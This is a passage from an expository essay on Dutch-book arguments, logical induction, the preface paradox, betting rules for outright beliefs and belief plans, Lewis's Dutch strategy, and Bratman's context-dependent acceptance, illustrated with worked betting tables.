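The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If it kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 50, for instance, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for everything the axioms refute, and if A provably entails B, B's limiting price is at least as high as A's. Sentences the axioms leave undecided have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1. A logical inductor is therefore logically omniscient in the limit.

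A reasoner could achieve much of this by pricing everything at 0 and raising the price to 1 whenever a proof turned up. The more interesting guarantees concern sentences that won't be proved until much later. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems, the price on day *n* of the *n*th theorem approaches 1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

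"Logical Induction" considers a sequence of sentences of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", for digits so far out that nobody can compute them in time. If no efficient method can pick out some of these sentences as more or less likely to be true than the rest, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 99 cents, a trader could sell shares every day and pay out on only about one in ten of them. The prices of the ten possible answers for a digit also approach a total of about 1 dollar, long before anyone knows which answer is right. When the list of theorems later reaches a particular digit, the price of each answer goes to 0 or 1 dollar.

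Ten cents is therefore a defensible price for a bet on a digit that one cannot compute. The criterion supports this price on the basis of what a trader could earn from a whole series of similar bets. It implies nothing about the price of a single sentence on a single day, such as Nora's price for the millionth digit this afternoon.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a program can meet the criterion. In a market with only one trader, the trader's orders depend on the prices that the program is about to choose. The program looks for prices at which the trader either makes no trades or only buys at 1 dollar and sells at 0 dollars, since such trades cannot make a profit in any world. The proof that these prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, keeping every price between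 0 and 1 dollar. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged, and those are the prices the program needs.

Without continuity, a trader might want to trade at every possible price. For example, a sentence could be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader could then buy it at any price below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at any other price, when it is false.

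The program approximates these prices by trying one candidate after another. On day *n* it accepts prices at which the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world, so the trader's gains over all days add up to less than 1 dollar.

The program combines the infinitely many efficiently computable traders into one pool. It adds one trader each day, scales down the traders' orders so that none can lose more than a set budget, and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. The weights keep their combined losses from ever exceeding 2 dollars. If any trader could make unlimited gains, its share of the pool would also grow without limit, and the others' losses could not cancel it, so the pool would make unlimited gains too. But the program sets each day's prices so that the pool never gains as much as 1 dollar, and therefore no trader exploits the market.

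### No promise for today

The criterion concerns only what happens in the long run, so it forbids nothing on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we could set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor. Nora could keep her contradictory credences about the rain for a thousand days and still meet the criterion. No program can calculate how long we must wait for the price of a given theorem to come close to 1. If one could, we could find out whether a given sentence has a proof by waiting that long and checking its price, but no program can decide this for arithmetic.

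The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Its inventors describe its running time as "abysmal" and compare it to other idealised models of reasoning that have been useful only in theory. It cannot direct its computation to the question at hand, such as a digit that someone has just offered to bet on.

A bookmaker with enough computing power can still beat the reasoner. If he knows one digit in advance, he can make a limited profit before the price catches up, and he can keep winning forever if he can compute the whole series of remote digits while the market prices them at 10 cents. The reasoner can lose these bets and still meet the criterion, just as we don't blame Nora for losing to a man who has seen the coin.

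Hacking's approach is weak, but it is more useful for judging what someone believes today. Logical induction is impressive because its few requirements imply so many other properties. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a theory of reasoning about unproved statements. They designed their algorithm to meet only two of these, that a program can carry it out and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and ten others followed.

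### Consequences nobody has asked about

The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised a separate objection to closure in *Change in View* (1986). His objection applies even to consequences that a person could see in an instant. If Nora believes that her hotel is near the station, it follows that the hotel is near the station or the moon is made of cheese, that the hotel is near the station or the moon is made of butter, and so on without end. Storing all of these consequences would use up memory and attention that she needs for other things. Harman concluded that people should not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, because they should not clutter their minds with trivialities.

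Whether a bookmaker could profit from a reasoner's missing beliefs depends on how we interpret her silence. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) calls someone *incoherent* if she agrees to certain sentences but denies one that follows from them, and *incomplete* if she merely fails to agree to it.

A bookmaker cannot exploit a person merely because her prices are incomplete. Nora has no price for a ticket on the hotel or the cheese, so he cannot buy one from her cheaply. He has to ask for a price first, and after a moment's thought she will name one at least as high as her price for the hotel alone. He can take her money only if she names a lower one, and by then he has asked her about the consequence. If she still cannot see it, she is in the same position as she was with the digit of pi.

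Nora doesn't sell tickets on matters she has never considered. She would be easier to exploit if her silence counted as a price of zero. On any given day, the algorithm for logical induction gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences and prices the rest at zero. A trader who had not yet joined the pool could therefore pick a theorem that no other trader had ordered and get shares in it for nothing.

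The reasoner can still lose money through a consequence she hasn't drawn. If she decides to stay until Monday without noticing that her booking leaves her no room on Sunday, she may have to pay a lot for a last-minute bed. No bookmaker could have made that loss certain, because she might have gone home on Sunday anyway. But the risk of it is a good reason to draw this particular conclusion, and Harman's objection about clutter doesn't apply, because she needs to know where she can sleep on Sunday.

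## Firm beliefs, and plans for revising them, that are inconsistent or not closed

A bookmaker could derive betting prices from Nora's credences, but not from her outright belief that she has her hotel room for Friday and Saturday night only. Extending the Dutch book argument to outright beliefs therefore requires supplying a price, and the choice of price determines whether someone can hold inconsistent beliefs without being open to a sure loss.

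### An author who expects mistakes

Nora's aunt has written a guidebook to Lyon that contains 200 statements about fares, streets and opening hours. She has checked and believes each one. But readers found mistakes in all her earlier guidebooks, so she also believes, and writes in the preface, that this one must contain some too. Her 201 beliefs are inconsistent, because the preface is false if all 200 statements are true.

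This is the *preface paradox*, which has a counterpart for intentions. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, pointed out that such an author seems perfectly rational, since she has learned from experience, although philosophers commonly denied that anyone could rationally hold incompatible beliefs. He tentatively suggested that each of her beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. She would then have to change her beliefs to make the set rational, an implication he called "perhaps unwelcome". It is awkward for the aunt because she has no reason to give up any particular statement, and to give up the preface she would have to ignore her own record.

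Makinson later became more tolerant of inconsistent beliefs. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepts that they can be rational and looks for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them. He also treats the rule that lets us join two conclusions into one as "lossy", which fits the aunt's situation. Suppose she has a credence of 0.99 in each of her book's 200 statements and regards the possible mistakes as independent. Her credence that all 200 are true is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so her credence that the book contains a mistake is about 0.87.

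On the *threshold view*, also called the Lockean thesis, a person should believe a proposition if her credence in it is high enough. If the threshold is 0.85, the aunt should believe all 200 statements and the preface too. Her credences obey the laws of probability, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her using them as prices. The inconsistency appears only when we replace the credences with outright beliefs.

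### Inconsistent beliefs at a price

Daniel Rothschild proposed a betting rule for outright beliefs, and *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings* (Rooyakkers 2025) sets it out and extends it to plans. We fix a threshold *t*, usually above one half. For each proposition Nora believes, she is willing to pay *t* euros for a ticket that pays 1 euro if the proposition is true. For each proposition she does not believe, she is willing to sell such a ticket for *t* euros. The bookmaker decides which tickets to trade and how many of each. A *one-way* Dutch book uses only tickets she buys, while a *two-way* Dutch book may also use tickets she sells.

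Suppose Nora believes that Paul will come to dinner on Saturday and that Quentin will too. Because the two men have quarrelled, she also believes they will not both come. At a threshold of 0.70, she pays 2.10 euros for three tickets, one on each belief.

| Who comes | Ticket on Paul | Ticket on Quentin | Ticket on "not both" | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Only Paul | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
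| Only Quentin | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.10 |

At most two of the three tickets can pay, so she is certain to lose when *t* is more than 2/3. At thresholds of 2/3 or lower, the bookmaker cannot build a sure loss from these beliefs, whatever stakes he chooses. If each of the first three rows has a credence of 1/3 and the last has none, then each of Nora's beliefs has a credence of 2/3, because it is true in two of those three rows. Tickets that cost no more than 2/3 of a euro then have expected values of at least zero so, as with coherent betting prices, no collection of them can lose in every row.

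The same reasoning applies to any *n* beliefs that are inconsistent only when taken all together, so that any *n* − 1 of them could be true. The *n* tickets cost *nt* and pay at most *n* − 1, because at least one belief must be false. The buyer therefore loses for certain if *t* is more than (*n* − 1)/*n*. For each belief, there is a possible case in which it is false and all the others are true. Giving each of these *n* cases a credence of 1/*n* gives every belief a credence of (*n* − 1)/*n*, which rules out a sure loss if *t* is no higher than that.

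The bound is 1/2 for a belief and its direct denial, and 200/201, or about 0.995, for the aunt's 201 beliefs. At her threshold of 0.85, she would pay 170.85 euros for all the tickets and make money unless the guidebook contained more than thirty mistakes. The argument from sure loss therefore counts strongly against a contradiction among a few beliefs, but hardly at all against an honest preface to a long book. This seems right, and it supports the betting rule.

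The threshold above which a loss is certain also depends on how many of the beliefs can be true together. Suppose Nora's car has two free seats and she believes, of each of five friends, that he or she will travel in one of them. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, so checking them in pairs would not reveal the inconsistency, but no more than two can be true. Five tickets cost 5*t* euros and pay at most 2 euros, so she loses for certain at any threshold above 0.4.

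Nora can avoid the loss over dinner by giving up any one of the three beliefs. She could also keep all three and refuse to buy the tickets together, since she can see that together they cost 2.10 euros and pay at most 2.

### Beliefs that are not closed

Suppose Paul and Quentin have made up. Nora now believes that Paul will come and that Quentin will come, but she has no belief that both will. This violates agglomeration. At a threshold of 0.80, she buys a ticket on each man for 80 cents and sells a ticket on "both will come" for 80 cents. If both come, she collects on two tickets and pays out on one, so she gains 20 cents. She also gains 20 cents if only one comes, but she loses 80 cents if neither does.

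Changing the stakes would not let the bookmaker turn these attitudes into a sure loss for Nora at any threshold below 1. She loses when both men come only if she sold more tickets on the joint statement than she bought on the two single statements combined, and she loses when neither comes only if she sold fewer. These conditions cannot both hold. The bookmaker cannot make a weak Dutch book against her either. To avoid paying her in both of those cases, he would have to make the numbers equal, and she would then gain whenever just one man came.

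A failure of single-premise closure is a little more costly. Nora believes that she has the room only for Friday and Saturday nights, but has not concluded that she doesn't have it on Sunday. She buys a ticket on the belief and sells one on its consequence at the same threshold.

| What the hotel has booked | Ticket bought on "Friday and Saturday only" | Ticket sold on "no room on Sunday" | Net result |
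|---|---|---|---|
| Friday and Saturday | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Friday only | −0.80 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Friday to Sunday | −0.80 | +0.80 | 0 |

She can lose a euro and can never gain, so this is a weak Dutch book. With her tickets on the rain, the gap between the two prices guaranteed the bookmaker's profit. Here both tickets sell for 80 cents, so he profits only if the consequence is true and the belief is false. Someone who is certain that there is no booking for Friday alone expects no loss from these trades.

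Weak Dutch books are informative only when the threshold is below 1. At a threshold of exactly 1, Nora would pay 1 euro for a ticket that pays 1 euro if the hotel is near the station. She could lose money on that ticket but never gain any, even if her beliefs were impeccable.

### Rothschild's two theorems

Rothschild calls a set of beliefs *Lockean Compatible* at threshold *t* if some credence function that obeys the laws of probability gives every belief in the set a credence of at least *t*. His first theorem is that, if there are finitely many possible cases, a person is safe from one-way Dutch books if and only if her beliefs are Lockean Compatible.

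The second theorem also covers the propositions she does not believe. A set of beliefs is *Almost Lockean Complete* at *t* if some credence function gives every proposition in the set at least *t* and every proposition outside it at most *t*. It is called "almost" because a proposition with a credence of exactly *t* may be in the set or outside it. A person is safe from two-way Dutch books if and only if her beliefs are Almost Lockean Complete.

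Both proofs use a table with a row for every case and a column for every bet that the rule allows. Each entry is Nora's gain or loss on that bet in that case. The bookmaker chooses a stake for each column, and he has a Dutch book if his stakes make the total in every row negative. A credence function gives a weight to each row. If it gives credence *c* to a proposition that Nora believes, her average gain from the bet on it is *c*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *c*)*t*, or *c* − *t*. For a proposition she does not believe, her average gain is *t* − *c*. So the credence function fits her beliefs exactly when no column has a negative average.

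If such a function exists, every combination of bets has an average result of at least zero, so no combination can lose in every row. The harder half of the proof shows that the function exists whenever the bookmaker has no Dutch book. This follows from a version of Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. Geometrically, the results that the bookmaker can produce with different stakes form a cone. If that cone never enters the region where Nora loses in every row, a flat boundary separates the two, and its slope gives a weight for each row. Scaling these weights to add up to 1 turns them into credences.

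The credences need not be Nora's own, and she may not have any. Rooyakkers stresses that being Almost Lockean Complete is a property of the beliefs alone. Nora could therefore be safe from Dutch books even if she believed things she was not at all confident of. So the theorems do not show that people should believe whatever they are confident of.

Given the betting rule, Dutch-book arguments do support some closure. Anyone who fails to believe a logical truth will sell a ticket on it for *t* euros and have to pay out 1, so she loses for certain when *t* is below 1. If she believes P but not its consequence Q, a credence function can still fit her beliefs by giving both propositions exactly *t*, but it must then give zero credence to Q being true without P. Rooyakkers proves that avoiding *weak* Dutch books requires a credence function that gives every possible case some positive credence.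 If Q could be true without P, any such function makes Q more probable than P, so anyone who believes P must also believe Q.

Betting arguments give no comparable support to agglomeration, and can even count against it. Nobody can exploit the aunt while she keeps her 200 beliefs separate. If she joined them into a single belief that the text contains no mistakes, while keeping the preface, she would have two beliefs that directly contradict each other. Tickets on these two beliefs would cost her 1.70 euros and pay exactly 1 euro, so she would lose 70 cents for certain.

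### Betting against what one does not believe

These results about closure all depend on the half of the rule that makes Nora *sell* tickets. If she only bought tickets on what she believed, lacking a belief could never make her exploitable, and she would be safest believing nothing, because then she would buy nothing.

The usual argument for the selling half relies on the threshold view. If Nora does not believe a proposition, her credence in it must be below *t*, so she should be glad to sell a ticket on it for *t*. But this applies only to someone who has a credence in the proposition and whose beliefs follow the threshold view. Nora might never have thought about the proposition, or she might have done so and suspended judgement. Rooyakkers leaves out suspended judgement for simplicity and counts everything a person does not believe as something she disbelieves.

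Suppose a raffle has ten numbers, exactly one of which will win. Nora believes this and everything that follows from it, but has no opinion about whether any particular number will win. Her beliefs are consistent and fully closed, but at a threshold of 0.80, under the rule she sells ten tickets, one for each number, at 80 cents each. Each ticket pays 1 euro if its number loses. She receives 8 euros and has to pay out 9, because nine of the numbers lose.

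To be safe, she would have to believe of at least five numbers that they will lose, because a credence function that fits her beliefs must give each remaining number at least a 0.20 chance of winning, and at most five numbers can have a chance that high. If she has no reason to treat any number differently, she must believe of each of the ten that it will lose, while also believing that one will win. The bound for those eleven beliefs is 10/11, or about 0.91, so they are safe at 0.80 despite being inconsistent. Under the two-way rule, then, a cautious person with consistent and closed beliefs can be exploited, while someone whose beliefs cannot all be true is safe.

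This is a good reason to reject the selling half as a general requirement. People who accept the threshold view may keep the selling half, but they hardly need the bets to establish single-premise closure. If P entails Q and Nora's credence in P is above the threshold, her credence in Q must be too, so the threshold view already requires her to believe Q.

The buying half is more plausible, but it also assumes that believing a claim is enough to justify paying a certain price for a bet on it. Nora believes that her hotel is near the station, but she might still refuse to risk 800 euros to win 200 on it. Rooyakkers allows the threshold to vary with the circumstances. He argues that some threshold must exist, because otherwise beliefs could not separate acceptable bets from unacceptable ones, as they are supposed to. But one could reply that credences do this, and that outright beliefs serve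 to settle questions so that people no longer have to calculate.

We can also restate the result without money. Suppose a true belief earns 1 − *t* points, a false one loses *t* points, and having no belief scores zero. These match the gains and losses on a ticket that costs *t*. With her three beliefs about the dinner and a threshold of 0.70, Nora scores −0.10 at best, whereas she would score zero if she had no beliefs about it. Rothschild proved that a person is open to a two-way Dutch book exactly when there is a way to weight the propositions by importance so that some other set of beliefs would score better in every possible case. The weights take the place of the bookmaker's stakes.

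This version fits the symptom reading better, because inaccuracy is a fault in beliefs whether or not anyone bets. It also gives the threshold a meaning. If a true belief has value *T* and a false one has negative value *F*, believing has positive expected value when the credence is above −*F*/(*T* − *F*). For someone who thinks a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 0.80. But as Rooyakkers acknowledges, the argument shows only that *some* acceptable way of scoring counts against her beliefs, while the corresponding argument for credences covers all of them. He thinks one is enough, but a person who weighted the propositions differently could reasonably ask why that way of scoring should matter to her.

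### Lewis's Dutch strategy

So far we have considered Nora's attitudes at a single moment. But her plan for the weekend also depends on news she has not yet received, and she may already have decided how she will react to it. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who plan to react in the wrong way, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Philosophers call it a *Dutch strategy*, because the bookmaker makes some of his offers later and only if certain news arrives.

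A museum's staff may call a strike on Friday. Let E be the statement that they call one, and H the statement that the museum is closed on Saturday. On Thursday, Nora's credence in E is 0.5 and her credence in "E and H" is 0.4, so her credence in H *given* E is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But she plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in H if she learns E.

On Thursday the bookmaker sells her, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays 1 euro if the museum is closed, and he promises to refund the price if the staff do not call a strike. He also sells her, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if they do call one. If they call a strike on Friday, he buys from her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays him 1 euro if the museum is closed.

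| | Strike called, museum closed | Strike called, museum open | No strike called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday's ticket on H, if E | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Friday's sale of a ticket on H | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Thursday's side bet on E | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Net result | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Without the side bet, she would lose 20 cents if the staff called a strike and nothing if they did not. The side bet spreads that loss over both outcomes. In general, the guaranteed loss is her credence in E times the difference between the credence she plans to have and her present conditional credence, which here is 0.5 × 0.2. William Talbott's supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia works through the opposite case, in which someone plans to become too confident. In that case, the bookmaker reverses the trades on H.

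The price of the refundable ticket follows from bets that Nora would already accept. She would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays 1 euro if E and H are both true, and 40 cents for one that pays 80 cents if E is false. Together they cost 80 cents and have the same payouts as the refundable ticket. This reasoning seems to rely on adding bets together, which the package principle allows and its critics reject. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that their objection apparently does not arise for Lewis's argument, and credits Skyrms with having shown why.

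Nora would be safe from such strategies if she planned to have a credence of 0.8. Friday's price would then match Thursday's price for the refundable ticket, and every bet in the sequence would have an expected value of zero by her present credences. Pettigrew's *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states the general rule, which he calls Plan Conditionalization. It applies to someone who knows she will learn exactly one statement from a list of mutually exclusive statements that cover all the possibilities. For each statement on the list to which she now gives nonzero credence, she should plan to respond to learning it by adopting her present credences conditional on it.

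The condition about the list is essential. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, argues that the theorems fail if two of the things a person might learn are compatible. For example, Nora might hear on Friday only that the staff have called a strike, or only that the director has resigned, when both could be true. People who do not plan to conditionalise can then be immune to a sure loss.

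Following the rule also doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani consider people who receive noisy signals about a question and bet on the answer after each one. They are safe from sure losses if and only if they update by Bayes' rule, even when they are wrong about how likely the signals are. But if they are wrong about this, they can be made to lose *on average*, whatever the right answer is.

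A version of the Monty Hall game, which Catonini and Lanzani also discuss, illustrates the difference. A host secretly assigns a contestant one of three doors at random, then opens a different door that he knows has no prize behind it. The contestant wrongly thinks the prize is equally likely to be behind either remaining door, so she pays 49 cents for a ticket that pays 1 euro if the prize is behind her door. She might win, but she loses about 16 cents on average, because wherever the prize is, she had only a one in three chance of being assigned that door.

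### The plan, not the change of mind

Lewis's bookmaker exploits Nora's plan on Thursday, before she has changed her mind. A simpler argument would try to exploit the change itself. Suppose that on Thursday Nora believes the museum will be open and buys a ticket on that for *t*. On Friday she hears about a strike, comes to believe the museum will be closed, and buys a ticket on that for *t*. She has paid 2*t* for two tickets, and exactly one of them pays, so she loses 2*t* − 1, which is 80 cents at a threshold of 0.90.

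This would prove far too much, because whenever someone stops believing a proposition and comes to believe its negation, the two bets add up to the same loss, however good her new evidence is. She could avoid the loss only by ignoring that evidence. Likewise, anyone whose credence in a statement falls from 0.8 to 0.6 can buy a ticket at the first price and sell it at the second, so only a person who never changes her credences is safe from every such pair of bets.

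These losses are certain only in hindsight. On Thursday the bookmaker does not know whether the staff will call a strike. If they do not call one, Nora may keep her belief, and he may have to pay her on the ticket he has sold. He could arrange the loss in advance only if he knew something she did not. In Lewis's strategy, by contrast, he needs to know only her present credences and her plan, which are available to her too.

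Christensen argues that even being vulnerable to a Dutch strategy does not show that someone is irrational. He compares it to a bet against two people, as Miller (2022) recounts in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*. If a husband and wife share a bank account and disagree about the weather, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by betting with each of them. Their disagreement does not make either of them irrational, and Christensen sees no reason to treat a disagreement between Nora on Thursday and Nora on Friday differently.

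The comparison is persuasive when her later attitudes simply differ from her earlier ones, but less so when she plans the difference. On Thursday she values a bet on H, to take effect if she learns E, at 80 cents. But she also plans to value the same bet at 60 cents if she learns E. She holds both valuations at once, as she did with the two tickets on her train connection, and no second person is involved. She could avoid the loss by foreseeing Friday's offer and refusing Thursday's, but the two valuations would still conflict.

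Forgetting is a harder case. Miller also reports Talbott's example of someone who knows what she had for breakfast today and expects to be less sure of it in a year. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket on it now and buy it back more cheaply next year. She can foresee the loss, but forgetting a breakfast is not irrational.

Whether forgetting counts against Lewis's argument depends on what we mean by a plan. Rooyakkers distinguishes three meanings: what a person is disposed to believe after learning something, what she intends to believe, and what she believes on the supposition that it is true. Someone who will forget what she had for breakfast is disposed to become less sure of it, but she does not intend to. If only intended or suppositional plans have to fit her present credences, the example does not count against the argument. If dispositions have to fit them too, anyone with an ordinary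 memory violates the requirement.

Ray Briggs proposed a test to separate Dutch strategies that reveal incoherence from those we can ignore. Mahtani argues in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that this test sets the standard of coherence too high and gives the wrong verdict on some cases of self-doubt. Miller doubts that any principled line exists, because he thinks the same kind of uncorrected fault lies behind ordinary Dutch books, Dutch strategies and disagreements between people. He also concludes that agents free of all such faults are not a model for human beings. But when someone has consciously adopted a plan, the conflict between her two valuations seems enough to show a fault, whatever we decide about forgetting.

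### Beliefs and belief plans together

Rooyakkers combines Lewis's idea with Rothschild's betting rule. He considers a person with a set of outright beliefs and a *belief plan*, which assigns a set of beliefs to each piece of evidence she might receive. She will receive exactly one piece, as in Pettigrew's rule. Her present beliefs determine which tickets she will buy and sell now, and her planned beliefs do the same for refundable tickets. If she plans to believe a proposition on learning E, she will pay *t* for a ticket on it that is refunded if E is false. If she plans not to believe it, she will sell such a ticket at that price.

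His theorem is that she is safe from two-way Dutch books if and only if a *single* credence function fits both her beliefs and her plans for revising them. The function must give at least *t* to everything she believes and at most *t* to everything she does not. Conditional on each piece of evidence to which it gives some credence, it must meet the same condition for the beliefs she plans to have on that evidence.

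The same credence function must fit both the beliefs and the plan. Suppose Nora believes that the museum will be open, and plans to believe that it will be closed whether or not the staff call a strike. Either part could be reasonable alone. The plan would make sense, for instance, if she thought that the building was flooded. But if she has both, the bookmaker can sell her a ticket on "open", a ticket on "closed" that he refunds if there is no strike call, and another ticket on "closed" that he refunds if there is one. After the refund, she has paid 2*t* for tickets that return exactly 1 euro, so she loses 2*t* − 1.

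This is the same amount she lost by changing her mind after real news, but now she can see on Thursday that she will lose it. No single credence function could fit her attitudes, because her credence that the museum will be open must be an average of her credences given a strike call and given none, and that average cannot be high if both of them are low.

A more ordinary plan can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose Nora believes that the museum will be open and that the staff will call a strike, and plans to believe that the museum will be closed if they do. Her two beliefs are consistent, and the plan is sensible. At a threshold of 0.80, she pays 2.40 euros for three tickets, one on each belief and one on the museum being closed, which is refunded if there is no strike. If the staff call a strike, she gets 1 euro for having predicted it and 1 euro from one of the two tickets on the museum,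 so she loses 40 cents. If they do not, she gets 80 cents back, but the other two tickets cost 1.60 euros and return at most 1 euro, so she loses at least 60 cents. She can avoid the sure loss by giving up either belief or by changing the plan.

The proof shows why the two parts must fit one function. Rooyakkers adds columns for the refundable bets to Rothschild's table and enters zero wherever the bookmaker refunds the price. Because the bookmaker can combine bets from any of the columns, a single set of weights for the rows must give every column an average of at least zero. The lemma that Rothschild used then completes the proof.

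The theorem permits some odd plans. If Nora believes that the museum will be open but plans to drop that belief whatever she learns, she buys a ticket on it for *t* and sells it back for *t*, so she neither gains nor loses. A credence of exactly *t*, before and after the news, fits both her belief and her plan. Planned beliefs also need not fully satisfy single-premise closure, even if we count weak Dutch books. If she plans to believe P on learning E, she has to plan to believe its consequence Q only if E and Q could both be true while P is false. Otherwise, the bookmaker refunds the bets on which she might have lost.

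The theorem also does not tie the plan to Nora's actual credences. She could be nearly certain that a strike would close the museum, plan to believe on hearing of one that it would stay open, and still be safe, provided that some other credence function fitted all her beliefs and plans. Bets based only on her beliefs and plans cannot establish that planned beliefs should match actual conditional credences, because those bets do not depend on how confident she is. Rooyakkers therefore gives a separate argument for this requirement, based on how accurate a person should expect her plan to be.

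## Assumptions that hold in one plan and not in another

Rooyakkers's theorem requires a single credence function to fit everything a person believes and plans to believe. The assumptions people make within their plans would often fail that test, because people assume one thing for one purpose and its opposite for another, sometimes with good reason.

### The builder's budget

In one of Bratman's examples, someone planning a large construction project must decide whether to do all the work at once or split it into two parts. He isn't sure he can pay for all of it now, and each subcontractor can give him only a range of possible costs. To check what he can afford, he assumes that every cost will be at the top of its range. He wouldn't assume this if he were betting on the actual total, with the closer guess winning.

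Suppose a builder has 28,000 euros. The carpenter estimates 10,000 to 14,000, the plumber 6,000 to 9,000 and the electrician 4,000 to 7,000. The builder adds up the top figures for his budget and gets 30,000, so he splits the project. He might add up the middle figures for the bet and guess 25,000. He is cautious about the budget because running out of money halfway would be much worse than putting off half the work unnecessarily.

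Bratman gives five reasons for accepting what one doesn't believe. One is that a mistake in one direction would be worse than a mistake in the other. The rest are to simplify one's reasoning, to cooperate with other people, to honour a special relationship, and to be able to plan at all. Someone might take a friend's innocence for granted when inviting guests to dinner, but not when sitting on the jury. A soldier who doubts that he will survive the day still has to assume that he will in order to plan it.

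Unlike belief, acceptance depends on context. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, quotes two further contrasts from Bratman. Belief is not normally under our direct control, whereas what a person accepts can be a matter of choice. Belief is also subject to an ideal of agglomeration, but a person need not agglomerate what she accepts across contexts. The builder has to combine the assumptions within his budget to get a total, but he need not combine any of them with his guess for the bet.

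Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, argues that beliefs and goals explain all this without a further attitude. The builder believes that very high costs are unlikely but possible, and he wants to avoid financial trouble. This explains why his caution is sensible, but not what he gains by making the assumption, which is that he can stop weighing the chances and add up three numbers. But if Paglieri is right, a bookmaker has no inconsistency to exploit, because the builder has one set of beliefs and different goals.

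### Two tickets on one train

Nora has a credence of 0.3 that her train will reach Lyon more than half an hour late. When she books dinner for Friday, she assumes the train will be late and asks for a table at nine, because the restaurant gives away the tables of people who don't turn up. When she tells Paul when to meet her on the platform, she assumes the train will not be late, because she doesn't want to wait there alone with her bags. The two assumptions contradict each other, but she can carry out both plans, because Paul can wait for her if the train is late and she can be early for dinner if it isn't.

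A bookmaker rings while she is booking the table and offers her a ticket for 90 euros that pays 100 if the train is late. She is taking the delay for granted, so she buys it, expecting to gain 10 euros. He rings again while she is writing to Paul and sells her a ticket for another 90 euros that pays 100 if the train is *not* late. She has paid 180 euros and will collect 100, so she loses 80 whether or not the train is late.

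This works only if both plans draw on the same money, the bookmaker can trigger each plan, and Nora relies on the same assumptions when she bets as when she plans.

People easily overlook the need for a common purse because most have only one. Lennertz mentions a lawyer who accepts for professional purposes that his client is not guilty, without believing it. If the lawyer bet the client's money on an acquittal and his own on a conviction, one of them would lose, but neither would be certain to lose. Keeping her dinner money and travel money in separate envelopes would not protect Nora from a sure loss, because all the money is hers.

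Her assumptions are much less likely to govern her bets. Bratman's point is that the builder's assumptions do not. Some writers on artificial intelligence instead treat acceptance as a matter of high probability. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) allows people to act on "practical certainty" when their uncertainty is negligible, and tells them to calculate expected utilities when it isn't. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) lets the level required for acceptance depend on the stakes, and warns against betting at 1000:1 on a statement whose probability rests on an acceptance level of only 0.99.

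On this approach, if every plan requires a probability above one half, a person with coherent credences can't accept in one plan that the train will be late and in another that it won't. Nora can make both assumptions only because at least one of them is a precaution, and a precaution is a poor guide to what a ticket is worth. By her credences, the ticket that pays if the train is late is worth 30 euros, and the ticket that pays if it isn't is worth 70. So the bookmaker can exploit her only if she forgets that she made an assumption as a precaution and treats it as a forecast.

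That mistake is easier to make with ordinary purchases than with bets. Nora might pay 12 euros to keep the hotel desk open, which helps only if the train is late, and 20 euros for a museum tour that she can join only if it isn't. She is sure to waste one payment, but if each purchase is worth 100 euros to her in the case it is meant for, she has paid 32 euros for a certain benefit of 100. She would be sure to lose only if the two prices added up to more than 100 euros. That can happen if she ignores the case in which each purchase is useless, because she may then pay nearly 100 euros for each.

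### Changing one's mind between offers

The bookmaker also has to deal with Nora while she is using one plan and then while she is using the other. Whether this shows that she is irrational may depend on how quickly she switches. Lennertz discusses two bets from the philosopher Adam Elga. One loses 10 dollars if it rains tomorrow and wins 15 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse, so taking both gains 5 dollars whatever the weather. Suppose someone's credence in rain is a range from 10 to 80 percent, and she has to settle on a number to decide. If she uses 80 percent for the first bet, she expects to lose 5 dollars on it and refuses. If she then uses 10 percent for the second, she expects to lose 7.50 and refuses that too, so she misses the sure gain of 5 dollars.

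The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks such a pair of refusals can be rational. In her example, a woman's elderly mother will move in either with her or with her sister in a distant city. One day the woman expects her mother to be happier living with her, and refuses to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. The next day, without new evidence, she has second thoughts and refuses to trade 5,000 air miles for six bus tickets. Making both trades would have left her one bus ticket better off. Moss considers this a familiar way of changing one's mind, and permissible even if the woman knew both offers were coming.

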